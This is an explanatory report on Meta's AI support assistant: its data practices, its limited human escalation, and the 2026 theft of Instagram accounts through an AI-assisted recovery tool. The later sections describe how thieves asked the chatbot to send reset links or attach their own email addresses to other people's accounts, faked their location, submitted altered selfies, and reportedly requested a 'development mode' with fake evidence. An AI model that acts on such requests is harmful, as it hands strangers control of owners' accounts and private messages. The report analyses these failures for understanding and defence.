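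The announcement also did not explain how the assistant verified the identity of people asking for login help. Meta did not say whether the assistant used the device, location and selfie checks described in December or different ones, or whether it would ever pass an uncertain case to a person. These details became important within weeks, when thieves began using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts.

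### The model behind the assistant

Meta's announcement and product pages do not name the language model that runs the assistant. The shared name suggests a connection with the general Meta AI assistant, but the two could run on different models.

In April, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its AI research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The model initially ran the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to bring it to Facebook, Instagram and its other products within weeks. On May 12, Meta said it was bringing the model everywhere. It did not mention the support assistant in connection with either step. Meta released the assistant before announcing Muse Spark, so the assistant probably started on an older model, and it may or may not have moved to the new one since.

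If outside researchers knew which model the assistant used, they could test how often it misread requests and how easily a user could manipulate it. To judge how much harm a manipulated model could do, they would also need to know which tools Meta connected to it and what each tool checks before acting. Meta published no technical description of those tools or checks with the release.

### What the assistant reads and what Meta keeps

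According to Meta's product page, the assistant bases its guidance on the user's "account, device, and recent activity". To explain a removal, it needs to find the post and the decision, and to give the right menu path, it needs to identify the user's phone. Meta does not list the records the assistant can open, so "recent activity" might cover only recent logins and setting changes, or it might also include searches, viewed posts and private messages.

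Meta's privacy policy describes what the company collects from conversations with its AI products in general. Facebook revised the policy in December 2025 to cover "AI at Meta", the company's collective name for generative AI features across its products. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the company collects the prompts people write, the responses they receive, the actions they request and the feedback they give. Meta can share this information across its products and with integrated partners. The policy also covers material about a user that someone else gives to the AI. Its definition of prompts, quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, includes questions, messages, media and "other information you or others share".

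A support chatbot that uses generative AI appears to fit this description, especially the words "actions requested". The clause about other people also matters, because a user reporting an impostor or a harasser may paste in that person's messages, and Meta would then hold information from someone who never opened the assistant.

The revised policy also lets Meta use AI conversations to personalize ads and content. For example, if someone chats with Meta AI about hiking, the company may learn that they are interested in hiking (Meta, 2025). Support chats can be more sensitive, since people may use them to describe a stolen account, a scam that cost them money or harassment by a former partner. Meta does not say in its announcement or product pages for the assistant whether it uses these conversations for ads. The general policy seems broad enough to allow it, but that doesn't establish that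 Meta does it.

There is better evidence that Meta uses support chats to improve its AI. On June 3, 2026, a Facebook help page had a notice for the support assistant that read, "Your interactions with AIs will be used to improve AI at Meta". The notice is quoted in ConductAtlas' *Meta AI Labeling Policy* (2026), an entry in an automated record of changes to companies' policies. Users of the assistant also agreed to Meta's AI terms.

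ConductAtlas recorded on May 15 that the sentence about improving AI had disappeared and that the page now referred to "Meta Terms, AI terms and Privacy Policy". The page gained four sentences on May 28. The next day, ConductAtlas recorded that the notice had been removed again and classed this as a loss of transparency for users. The notice was back five days later.

Meta may have shown different notices to different visitors throughout, which is a simpler explanation than repeated edits to the page. The spelling also switched between "Help Centre" and "Help Center" from one capture to another, as it would if the tracker were loading British and American versions of the same page. If the notices did vary by visitor, the record is weak evidence of a change in policy, though it still shows that Meta told at least some users it would use their support conversations to improve its AI.

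Meta does not say in its announcement or product pages how long it keeps support conversations, whether employees or contractors can read them, or whether users can delete them. Users may also want to keep a record, because if the assistant changes the wrong setting or confirms a change that never happened, the conversation may be the only evidence of what they asked for.

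## How the assistant differs from Meta's earlier support

The assistant is more flexible than Meta's earlier free support, and on Facebook it can do more for the user. However, Meta did not announce a way to reach a person through it.

| | Support before December 2025 | Assistant in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Articles, forms and recovery pages at any hour | Any hour |
| Price | Free, but access to staff cost from $11.99 a month in the US | Free |
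| Speed | Articles at once; forms could take weeks or get no reply | Reply typically in under five seconds; time to a solution not published |
| Languages | Many for articles; English in the live chat trial | All those Facebook and Instagram support, for support topics |
| Can the tool act? | Recovery pages sent codes and links; forms passed requests on | Yes on Facebook; mainly answers on Instagram |
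| Can users reach a person? | Meta Verified subscribers and a few people in trials | No handover announced; Meta Verified is separate |
| Who decides who owns the account? | Automated checks, with staff reviewing some cases | Not published |

Meta's product page, *Customer support*, contrasts the assistant with help centers that "just point you to articles". That description is accurate for the help articles but omits the recovery pages, which already sent reset links without human involvement. The bigger change is that users can type any request into a chat instead of being limited to a form's fields. An owner whose account has been both hacked and disabled can now describe the whole situation at once, but a thief also has more room to make requests the designers did not expect.

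### Meta's claims about speed and satisfaction

In its main announcement, Meta said the assistant could respond "typically in under five seconds". Meta's other post that day omits "typically". Neither post gives an average or the share of replies that take longer, and both describe how quickly the assistant replies, not how long it takes to solve a problem.

Meta added that this dramatically reduced waiting compared with searching the Help Center or outside websites. But a search also returns results within seconds. Users spend most of their time finding the right article and following it, and they still have to follow any instructions the assistant gives them. A fair comparison would time both methods from the first question to the finished change. The assistant might well be faster for a privacy setting, because it can make the change itself. Saving a few seconds at the start hardly matters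 for a disputed ban if the decision takes a week.

Meta also said that among people who gave feedback, "the majority report a positive experience". It gave no count or percentage, so the majority could be 51% or 95%. The people who gave feedback may also be a small share of all users. The rest might be less satisfied than those who responded, or more satisfied, since angry users are often the most eager to leave a rating.

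Meta published the claim on the day of the wide release, so the feedback must have come mostly from people in the earlier, limited rollout. Meta did not say when it asked for their feedback. If it asked at the end of the chat, a user might have rated a clear and polite answer highly before finding out that it didn't work.

Better evidence would start with the share of cases solved for each type of request, because thousands of easy questions about notifications could hide a poor record on stolen accounts. Repeat contacts would help check that figure. If many people return with the same problem within a week or a month, Meta is counting cases as solved too early. Meta would also need to report wrongful account changes, including recoveries by someone other than the owner.

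All these figures need a comparison group. Meta could have created one in December, when only some Facebook users had the assistant. If it chose those users at random, it could have compared their results with those of users who had only the older tools. Comparing people who chose to open the assistant with people who filled in a form would be less reliable, since the second group probably had harder problems.

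In its March announcement, Meta reported that an AI system for content enforcement had found twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, but it gave no equivalent figures for support.

### Users' experience from March to May 2026

Detailed accounts from people who used the assistant in its first months are scarce. The best-documented complaints from around that time concern disabled accounts, and it is unclear from the reports whether the assistant was involved.

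Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March, Meta notified her that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion over fraud and deception. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Meta never told her which post was the problem.

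Meta advertises that the assistant can explain removals, so Hanson needed the kind of help Meta was promising, but her case does not show that she asked the assistant and got a bad answer. A Meta spokesman said that older AI tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised with the company. That may explain the bans, but not why users had such trouble getting them reviewed.

Meta locked Amy Friend, who sells quilting patterns in Massachusetts, out of Instagram twice after accusing her of posting explicit or inappropriate material. According to Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*, she recovered the account several weeks after contacting a local television station, which contacted Meta for her. She had also contacted the state attorney general and a US senator's office, and nobody explained which effort worked. The station gives no dates for the lockouts, which may have begun before the assistant's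 release.

By then the Massachusetts attorney general's office had confirmed a rise in lockout complaints and was sending users a list of tips from Meta. The tips quoted by the station direct people to the older recovery channels, not the assistant. They list the "My Account is Compromised" button on Facebook and a support request page on Instagram, where Meta may ask for an identity document or a selfie.

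Forum complaints are far more numerous but harder to assess. Reddit users reported that their accounts had been deleted and that they could not reach a person, and more than 60,000 people signed a petition for better explanations and human review of appeals. Few such posts include records that outsiders could check, and it is often unclear whether the user dealt with the assistant, an older form or an automated enforcement system. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, the group behind the petition also provides account recovery services, so it may have its own interest in the dispute.

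Meta's statement about feedback is almost the only favorable evidence. That doesn't mean the assistant usually failed, because someone who lost a business has more reason to call a television station than someone who changed a privacy setting in a minute. The complaints show that serious problems remained, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### When a person gets involved

Neither Meta's March announcement nor the product page mentions the assistant handing cases over to a human employee, or a way for users to request this. Victims of the Instagram thefts at the end of May said they had no way to escalate their problem to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

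The Decoder reported that formal disputes over stolen accounts go to manual review. Both reports can be correct, because an employee may examine a case without the user being able to speak to them. The owner can still get the account back this way, but can't correct a misunderstanding or ask what evidence is missing.

Meta's promise that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of disabled accounts also concerns who decides the appeal, not who talks to the user. It could mean that a person decides every appeal, or only those where the software's result is uncertain. A later case makes it hard to accept that a person decides every appeal. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, and told The Canadian Press that she could reach only AI chatbots (*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026).

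Within minutes of appealing, Ault learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to CBC reporting summarized in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). A reviewer could hardly have studied two decades of activity in that time, although someone might have looked at the account before the ban. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed to its blog post on support, including the March update about the assistant.

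The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, heard similar complaints. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the board upheld one ban but raised concerns about how Meta disables accounts in general. It had received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from users who thought no human had considered their appeals. Some had opened new accounts just to buy Meta Verified but got no meaningful help. Others lost their new accounts too, under a rule against returning after a ban.

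The Oversight Board acknowledged that these accounts were anecdotal, but said an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. It said users should be able to give their reasons in writing, and human review should have priority in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a permanent ban. The board did not call for human review of every appeal. It also thought AI assistants might help explain the rules if their answers matched the policies.

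Some users reached Meta's staff through contacts or publicity. The journalist who was threatened in the board's case got the account reviewed because she knew people at Meta. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group commemorating the end of slavery in the US, lost her accounts to hackers. According to Constantin, she sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Getting help depended partly on whom the user could reach, as it did with Meta's internal "Oops" channel.

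Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can also take a disputed ban to a certified dispute body outside Meta. Notebookcheck explains that the platform must cooperate and pay most of the cost, but does not have to follow the body's decision.

### The vendor plan and support staffing

Meta announced the assistant together with its plan to use fewer outside vendors, but that plan covered only content enforcement. AI would take over work such as repetitive checks of graphic content once the new systems consistently outperformed Meta's existing methods, and Meta would strengthen its own systems and workforce. Meta did not announce the same change for user support.

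There is little evidence on support staff. RTÉ cited a Reuters report from the previous week that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its workforce. A company spokesperson called this "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". According to Constantin, Meta laid off thousands of people in the following months, including some who judged accounts and handled appeals. *New AI tools for Facebook, Instagram to ‘reduce friction’* (Malinga, 2026) cites Business Insider on substantial job cuts as Meta moved from human moderators to AI reviewers.

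None of these reports gives the number of people who answered support requests before and after March. Enforcement cuts could still affect support, because someone has to review users' appeals against bans. Isgur's lawyers also allege that Meta cut its support staff heavily in early 2023, three years before the assistant's release. If they are right, few support jobs may have been left for the assistant to replace.

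Meta later made a similar change for outside developers, who build apps and services that connect to its platforms. In August 2026, an AI assistant became the "primary support path" on their support site, according to *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026). The post presents the assistant as an alternative to searching documentation or submitting a ticket and waiting. This suggests that Meta wanted AI to do more of its support work, but it doesn't show how many employees Meta kept.

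### The case for and against automation

When Meta introduced the support hub, Social Media Today argued for automation on the grounds that Meta could not possibly employ enough people to answer the millions of concerns its more than three billion users raise each day. It gave no source for the number of concerns, but a rough calculation supports the general point. At one million requests a day and ten minutes each, Meta would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

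This is a good argument for automating most requests, but a weaker one for leaving users without any human contact. If 1% of those million requests each needed an hour of a person's time, about 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them each day. Meta would have to identify the right 1%, and many users would claim to be in it. Even so, the size of its user base does not prevent Meta from offering human support to some users.

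Most users previously had no one to ask for help, so even a chatbot that solves only simple problems may be an improvement. Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University in Toronto, was more concerned with difficult cases such as account suspensions. He told The Canadian Press that suspensions were a matter of "platform accountability" rather than customer service, and that regulation should address people's ability to talk to a human at the company.

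The security argument against automation became prominent after thieves used an AI-assisted recovery tool to steal Instagram accounts. The security company Fortra argued that a human operator "would have hesitated" and would have sent the verification code to the email address already on file. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* also argued that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity first.

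Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security (2026) that callers can trick human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account, and that AI chatbots are just as vulnerable to persuasion. Meta insiders have also allegedly taken bribes to reset accounts.

Still, an employee who receives a strange request can ask a colleague, even if no rule covers it. Thieves also have to deceive employees one at a time, whereas a trick that works on a chatbot may work in thousands of conversations before the company notices. The company can then block the trick everywhere at once, which is harder with a large workforce.

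## April and May 2026: Instagram accounts stolen through AI-assisted recovery

On May 31, 2026, Meta discovered that strangers were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. The tool was meant for owners who could not log in, but a fault in Meta's software caused it to send password reset links to email addresses not associated with the accounts. Meta says the thefts began on April 17 and affected at most 20,225 people.

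The best account of the cause comes from Meta's letters to state officials. Many US states require companies to report breaches of their residents' personal data, and Meta sent one such report, *Incident Notification* (2026), to Nebraska's attorney general on June 5. In the short report, Meta named no victims and did not explain how it had found the problem. Journalists and security researchers filled in some of the missing details from videos and screenshots that hackers had posted on Telegram.

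### The faulty email check

Meta called the tool High Touch Support (HTS). A locked-out user could ask it for help and have a reset link sent by email. The system should have refused to send the link if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. According to Meta, it "did not properly verify" that the two matched and sent the link anyway. Opening the link therefore showed that a person had access to the address they gave, but not that they owned the account.

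Meta's wording leaves some doubt about whether the check was missing or broken. Its promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that a check existed but didn't work. A spokesperson referred to more than one check, saying in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* that "some of our internal backend checks failed".

Krebs on Security and 404 Media, working from the hackers' videos, reported that the chatbot agreed to link a new email address to the target's account, while Meta mentioned only a reset link sent to an outside address. A newly linked address could stay on the account and let the thief back in later. Meta advised users to check for recent changes to their email addresses and phone numbers, but this does not confirm the press reports, because a thief who had logged in could have made those changes without the chatbot.

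Several outlets also reported that the hackers faked their location to appear near the account's owner. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connected this with Meta's December statement that its systems recognized familiar devices and locations "better than ever". If the reports are right, the tool gave a lot of weight to location, which is easy to fake, and did not require a familiar device. SecurityWeek reported that the chatbot sometimes asked for a selfie and that hackers submitted altered photos of the victims. Meta's letter to Nebraska mentions neither check.

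### When the thefts began

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date of discovery. On June 12, Meta gave users the same two dates in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) and said it had determined them through an investigation.

Hackers may have known about the flaw earlier. 404 Media reported that Telegram users had been discussing it since March, and Quartz (2026) pointed out that Meta released the assistant widely that month. The Telegram users may have talked about the flaw for weeks before anyone used it successfully, or a software change in April may have made it usable. Meta's investigation may also have missed earlier thefts, in which case its count is too low.

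*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, says that a group of hackers discovered the bug in May, but one of its photo captions says March. May is too late for thefts that began in April, unless the reporters meant only the group that took the best-known accounts.

According to Meta's dates, the thefts went on for more than six weeks before the company noticed. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method began to spread through several Telegram channels on May 31, the same day Meta discovered the problem, so Meta may have learned of it from those posts, or from researchers who had seen them, rather than from its own monitoring.

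### The accounts that hackers took

The best-known victim was the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017. Over the last weekend of May, hackers used it to post pro-Iranian material, including a claim that the White House was "under Shiite control". They also took over the account of John Bentivegna, the Space Force's senior enlisted leader, and posted messages comparing the war in Iran to the US involvement in Vietnam. Press reports also listed the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe among the victims.

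The evidence linking these thefts to the recovery tool varies. Isaac and Tan saw internal Meta documents that listed SimpliSafe and a senior Space Force official among the affected accounts. According to Engadget, Meta confirmed to TMZ that someone had hacked the Obama account but did not explain how. 404 Media reported only that the takeover of Sephora's account coincided with the hackers' claims.

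Many of the thieves were probably after money, although political messages drew the most attention. Short usernames are scarce and sell for high prices. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers claimed to have seized names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. Buyers of stolen accounts include cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives, according to Isaac and Tan.

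### Who is included in the 20,225

Several different counts have appeared, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Count | Who or what it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 accounts | Accounts "affected", without a published definition | Internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan |
| 20,225 people | Everyone Meta reported as affected | Maine Attorney General |
| More than 3,500 accounts | Accounts whose usernames the hackers took and changed | Internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan |
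| 37 people | Affected users in Nebraska | Meta |
| 30 people | Affected users in Maine | Maine Attorney General |

Meta counted a user only if someone had reset the account's password through the tool, the account did not have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized person had probably logged in. Meta did not explain how it judged whether an unauthorized login was probable.

Meta called the figure of 20,225 an upper bound because rightful owners may have made some of the resets themselves. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox could have given a new address in good faith, and the faulty check would have accepted it. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which broke the news of the Maine filing, reported that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, which presents the upper bound as a minimum.

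The figure is an upper bound only for people who meet Meta's conditions. It excludes any thefts before April 17, as well as cases where thieves reset the owner's password but two-factor authentication kept them out. Those blocked attempts may explain much of the gap between 20,225 and 34,000.

ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all of these people in the United States, but Meta has not said that. Maine's form has a field for the total number of people affected in any country, and Meta did not break its total down.

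The two state figures suggest that many of the victims were abroad. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents and 67 affected users, or roughly 20 per million. At that rate, the United States would have about 6,700, a third of Meta's total of 20,225. The two states may not be typical, since thieves would probably find more valuable usernames in California or New York. But the rate in the other states would have to be about three times as high for all the victims to be American.

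The total averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days. Thefts were probably less frequent while a small group kept the method to itself and more frequent once videos were circulating. Meta has not published daily figures, so it is impossible to tell how many people earlier discovery would have protected.

### What the intruders could see

According to Meta, an intruder could see the account's email address and phone number, the owner's date of birth, profile information, posts, photos, videos, stories, direct messages and activity history. The company said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

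The direct messages are probably the most sensitive item. They include what other people wrote to the owner, and those people might not receive a notice. Email addresses and phone numbers are less private, but they help a thief write a convincing phishing message.

Meta told users that anyone who got into an Instagram account might also have had access to a connected account on Facebook or on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Owners of affected Facebook accounts would have received an email, and owners of affected Threads accounts would have received a notification in the app. Meta did not report how many connected accounts were affected.

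### Did the thieves get past two-factor authentication?

In its first article on the thefts, SecurityWeek reported that the attack "inexplicably" bypassed two-factor authentication, but gave no source or example. Better evidence indicates that thieves could reset the password of an account with two-factor authentication but could not log in to it.

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that an intruder could log in after the reset only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video said the same, according to Krebs on Security. This gives Meta's statement good support, because hackers advertising a method have little reason to understate what it can do. Krebs on Security added that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped the hackers. On June 10, Engadget corrected its article to say that thieves had used password resets to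 target accounts with two-factor authentication but had not compromised them.

An owner with two-factor authentication could easily mistake a password reset for a successful theft, because the old password no longer worked. SecurityWeek also reported that some victims said they were never notified of the reset attempts.

Meta's count of 20,225 accounts can't by itself show whether thieves bypassed two-factor authentication, because it includes only accounts without that protection. However, none of these outlets identified a victim of such a bypass, and SecurityWeek's later coverage of the Maine filing repeated Meta's explanation without mentioning one.

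If the Obama White House account was stolen through this tool, it presumably had two-factor authentication turned off. That is plausible for an account nobody had posted from in nine years, but more surprising for a large retailer or a senior military figure.

### Was the chatbot at fault?

Most of the press reported that hackers had tricked Meta's chatbot, but Meta wrote to the attorneys general that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

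Meta is probably right that the decisive fault lay in the software that sends the reset link. Authorization, the decision about whether a person may do something, belongs in that software rather than in the language model. If the software had compared the two addresses correctly, a hacker who fooled the chatbot would still have received no link. With the comparison broken, even a chatbot that followed its instructions perfectly might pass on a stranger's address, and the software would accept it.

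The hackers seem to have needed very little trickery. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language model security, thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model disobey its designers, because the hackers had simply asked for what they wanted. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told SecurityWeek that the bot "verified nothing about who was asking". He thought the industry paid too little attention to what AI systems should be allowed to do, compared with what they say.

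Meta's claim that the tool "functioned as intended" is harder to accept, though it may be true of the conversation, in which the chatbot collected an email address and passed it on. Meta also wrote that disabling the tool took the vulnerable code path out of use, so the faulty code was part of the service people reached through the tool, even if engineers had built it separately from the chatbot. That service failed to distinguish account owners from strangers, which account recovery requires.

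Meta has also not published the instructions it gave the model, so it is unclear whether the model failed along with the check. It did if Meta had told it to accept only addresses already on the account. Otherwise, the model made no error, and Meta was relying on the check alone. Meta's June 12 notice to users did not mention the AI, only "a bug in our account recovery system".

#### The confused deputy

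SecurityWeek called the flaw a "confused deputy" problem, in which a person gets a program to do something for them that they don't have the power to do themselves. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, explained the problem with a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in the company's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would put debugging information. One customer named the file that held Tymshare's billing records. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

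Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to keep the two separate. It should have used the company's authority only for the statistics, and the customer's for the file the customer had named. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

The Instagram tool was in a similar position because it had Meta's authority to issue reset links. A stranger with no authority over an account supplied its username and an email address, and the system used Meta's authority to connect them. Hardy's description also suggests how such a bug can arise without obviously bad code. A function that sends a link to a given address is safe as long as every program that calls it has already checked the address, but it becomes dangerous when someone connects a new program that doesn't.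 Meta has not said whether this happened.

Hardy preferred to give a program a "capability", a kind of key that identifies one file and grants permission to use it, instead of adding more checks. The customer would give the compiler a key to the customer's own file, but couldn't give it one to the billing records because the customer wouldn't have one. At Tymshare, the rules for opening a file had grown until they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down, and each new rule either created another security hole or broke a legitimate program.

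For account recovery, the equivalent would be to stop the chatbot from handling email addresses. It could ask the recovery software to send a link to "the address on file", which the software would look up itself. The request could then not include a stranger's address, and there would be no comparison of addresses to get wrong. The drawback is that owners who have lost access to their old mailbox would have to prove ownership some other way before a link could be sent to a new address.

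#### What the chatbot added

An ordinary web page could have had the same bug, and thieves could have exploited it faster there because a program can fill in a form more quickly than it can complete a chat. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) concluded that the chatbot was working within a recovery process that had too few safeguards, rather than acting on its own to give accounts away.

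Still, having a chatbot handle recovery made a failure like this more likely and harder to notice. In a chat, the user can suggest anything, including another address, which a standard reset page gives them no way to do. Designers have to anticipate every request people might make and every tool the model might use in response, and they can easily overlook one.

The chatbot also combined steps that a service might otherwise separate. Willison wrote that Meta had given it "the ability to fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". A delay like Google's, which waits 48 hours before sending a reset message to a newly added address, would have given many owners time to see a warning and object.

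Once the method worked, anyone who learned it could repeat it at any hour. An employee might have become suspicious after seeing the same odd request ten times in a day, but a chatbot usually handles each conversation without information from the others.

### Was High Touch Support the assistant's login help?

Meta has not made clear how HTS relates to the login help it announced in March. Both used AI to help people who could not get into Instagram, and the first thefts came about a month after Meta began offering login help in select cases in the US and Canada.

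The press treated them as the same product. Krebs on Security reported that the person in the hackers' video chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant, and this week in security published what it identified as screenshots of the assistant. The document attached to Maine's listing also has a file name that begins "Meta_AI_Support_Tool_Incident", but a file name is weak evidence, and this one could mean either a support tool belonging to Meta AI or an AI support tool belonging to Meta.

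Meta's internal documents point to something narrower. According to Isaac and Tan, the company decided after the thefts to pause "one ongoing experiment (IG Forgot Password Chat)" and to keep "all other entrypoints" (places where a user can start using a system) available. Meta similarly told Nebraska's attorney general that it would fix the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point". Most likely, users could reach HTS, or the assistant behind it, in several ways, and the faulty one was a chat offered to people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This chat may have been part of the login help announced in March, or a separate experiment that looked the same to users.

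The victims' locations might help answer this. If Meta was still offering login help only in the US and Canada, most victims should have been there, but the figures from Maine and Nebraska suggest many were elsewhere. However, Meta had planned to add more countries and may have done so by April. The hackers could also disguise their location, so they might still have used a tool limited to American and Canadian visitors to take accounts from other countries.

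Nothing in Meta's notices suggests that the thieves used the assistant available to logged-in users. At the time, that version could answer questions on Instagram but could not yet take the actions Meta had listed for Facebook.

### Meta's claim that AI could spot takeovers

Less than a month before the thefts began, Meta gave the example of an AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The Instagram thieves also changed passwords, and in more than 3,500 cases they edited the profile by changing the username.

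Meta's example could still be accurate despite the thefts. Meta was describing early tests and gave no figure for how many takeovers the system caught or missed. It planned to use the new systems more widely over the next few years, so this one may not have been monitoring most Instagram accounts in April. If it was, it failed to stop many thefts like the one in Meta's example.

The recovery tool may also have made the thefts harder to detect. Hackers who disguised their location would have avoided one of the three warning signs. The other two also appear in legitimate recoveries, because an owner who regains a stolen account chooses a new password and often has to undo the thief's changes to the profile. A detection system would have missed the thieves if it accepted every reset made through Meta's own tool, but it could not treat every such case as a theft without locking out the people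 Meta was trying to help.

Meta's figures on recovery may also count thieves' resets as successes. After the thefts, the company told the New York Times that its automated support "agents" had helped raise the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by 30% in the previous year. This appears to be the "relative success rate" figure from December, which Meta credited at the time to a wider set of changes.

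## June to December 2026: shutdown, repair and current availability

Meta disabled High Touch Support (HTS), the faulty recovery tool, on May 31, 2026. As of December 2026, there is no known announcement of its return. The rest of the support assistant stayed available.

### Securing the accounts

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in a June 5 letter that, on the day it identified the thefts, it took HTS and the faulty code out of service and canceled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. Otherwise, a thief who had already received a link could have used it after the shutdown.

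These steps did not remove thieves who had already logged in, so Meta required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account again. It also told affected users to reset their passwords through "secure, verified channels". Meta did not date the security check in its letter, but spokesman Andy Stone told TechCrunch that the company had secured the accounts on Monday, June 1, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some thieves may therefore have kept access for a day after the shutdown.

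Meta did not explain what the security check required. It would need to rely on something the thief could not have changed, such as an email address that was on the account before the theft. Owners who had used HTS legitimately may have struggled to pass such a check, because many had presumably turned to the tool after losing their old mailbox or phone.

Securing a stolen account also may not restore its username, because the thief can rename the account and register the old name on another one. Meta did not tell Nebraska's attorney general whether it had returned the usernames hackers had taken.

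### Notices to users

By June 2, several victims had received messages from Instagram about "suspicious activity" on their accounts, with instructions to reset their passwords. In its June 5 letter, Meta wrote that it still intended to notify affected users about the incident and recommend that they turn on two-factor authentication. The next day, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (2026) reported that Meta had already notified the victims. That report was probably premature, unless it was referring to the earlier warnings.

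The date of the formal notices is also unclear. Meta's notice to users is dated June 12, but the Maine Attorney General lists June 19 as the notification date. Meta filed its report with Maine on June 5, so June 19 was either a planned date or a later addition to the listing. Meta may also have sent the notices in batches. If some users were notified only on June 19, they got the full explanation 19 days after Meta discovered the problem.

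Meta sent the notices electronically and did not say whether it also used email addresses that thieves had since replaced.

Meta offered no identity theft protection, according to Maine's listing. Such services mostly watch for new loans and credit cards in the victim's name. They would have done little to stop a thief from using private messages and contact details to deceive the victim or the victim's friends, which was the more likely danger.

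### When the fix took effect

Press reports differ on when Meta stopped the thefts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, which relies heavily on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, dates an emergency fix to the evening of Friday, May 29. Krebs on Security cited the same blog but reported only that Meta had released a patch "over the weekend", which fits Sunday, May 31, better than Friday evening. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Meta AI Recovery Tool Flaw Exposed 20,000+ Instagram Accounts* that Meta withdrew the tool in early June.

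May 31 is the best-supported date. Meta gave it in a formal report to a state official, and the hackers' posts are consistent with it. On June 1, 404 Media reported that Meta seemed to have fixed the flaw within the previous 24 hours, based on posts in several Telegram hacking channels that the method no longer worked. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts the article in *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. Meta may have made a partial change on May 29, but that would mean it knew about the problem two days before the discovery date it gave the states.

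On June 1, Stone said that Meta had already fixed the issue. But the next day, more Instagram users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels that had spread the method claimed it still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch.

On June 3, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* named more people who said their accounts had been hacked. Jane Manchun Wong, known for finding unreleased features in apps, reported that someone had taken over a secondary account with a four-letter username and had again changed the password on Wong's main account. Both happened after Meta announced the fix. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, also said someone had hacked her Instagram account, which had a five-letter username.

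Users of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app. If Meta's servers still accepted the request that the button sent, a hacker could write a program to send it without the button. But Android Authority did not report seeing the method work after the fix, and Meta contradicted the claim in its letter, writing that it had removed the faulty code from the live service.

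Some of the later reports may have come from owners who discovered an earlier theft only after the news broke, or who mistook Meta's security check for a theft. Stone said some people might receive password reset notifications and others might have to answer security questions when they logged in. Thieves were still advertising usernames after the fix, but they could have taken them before it.

Wong's secondary account is harder to explain, because Wong said it had two-factor authentication, which should have stopped the original method. If a thief did get in, they probably used another method. The Decoder described one possibility, also from The CyberSec Guru, that used Facebook's recovery process. Attackers reportedly asked Meta AI to turn on a "development mode", then gave it an email address and fake evidence that the account had been hacked. According to The CyberSec Guru, the method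 still worked when The Decoder published its article, but neither Meta nor an independent researcher is known to have confirmed it.

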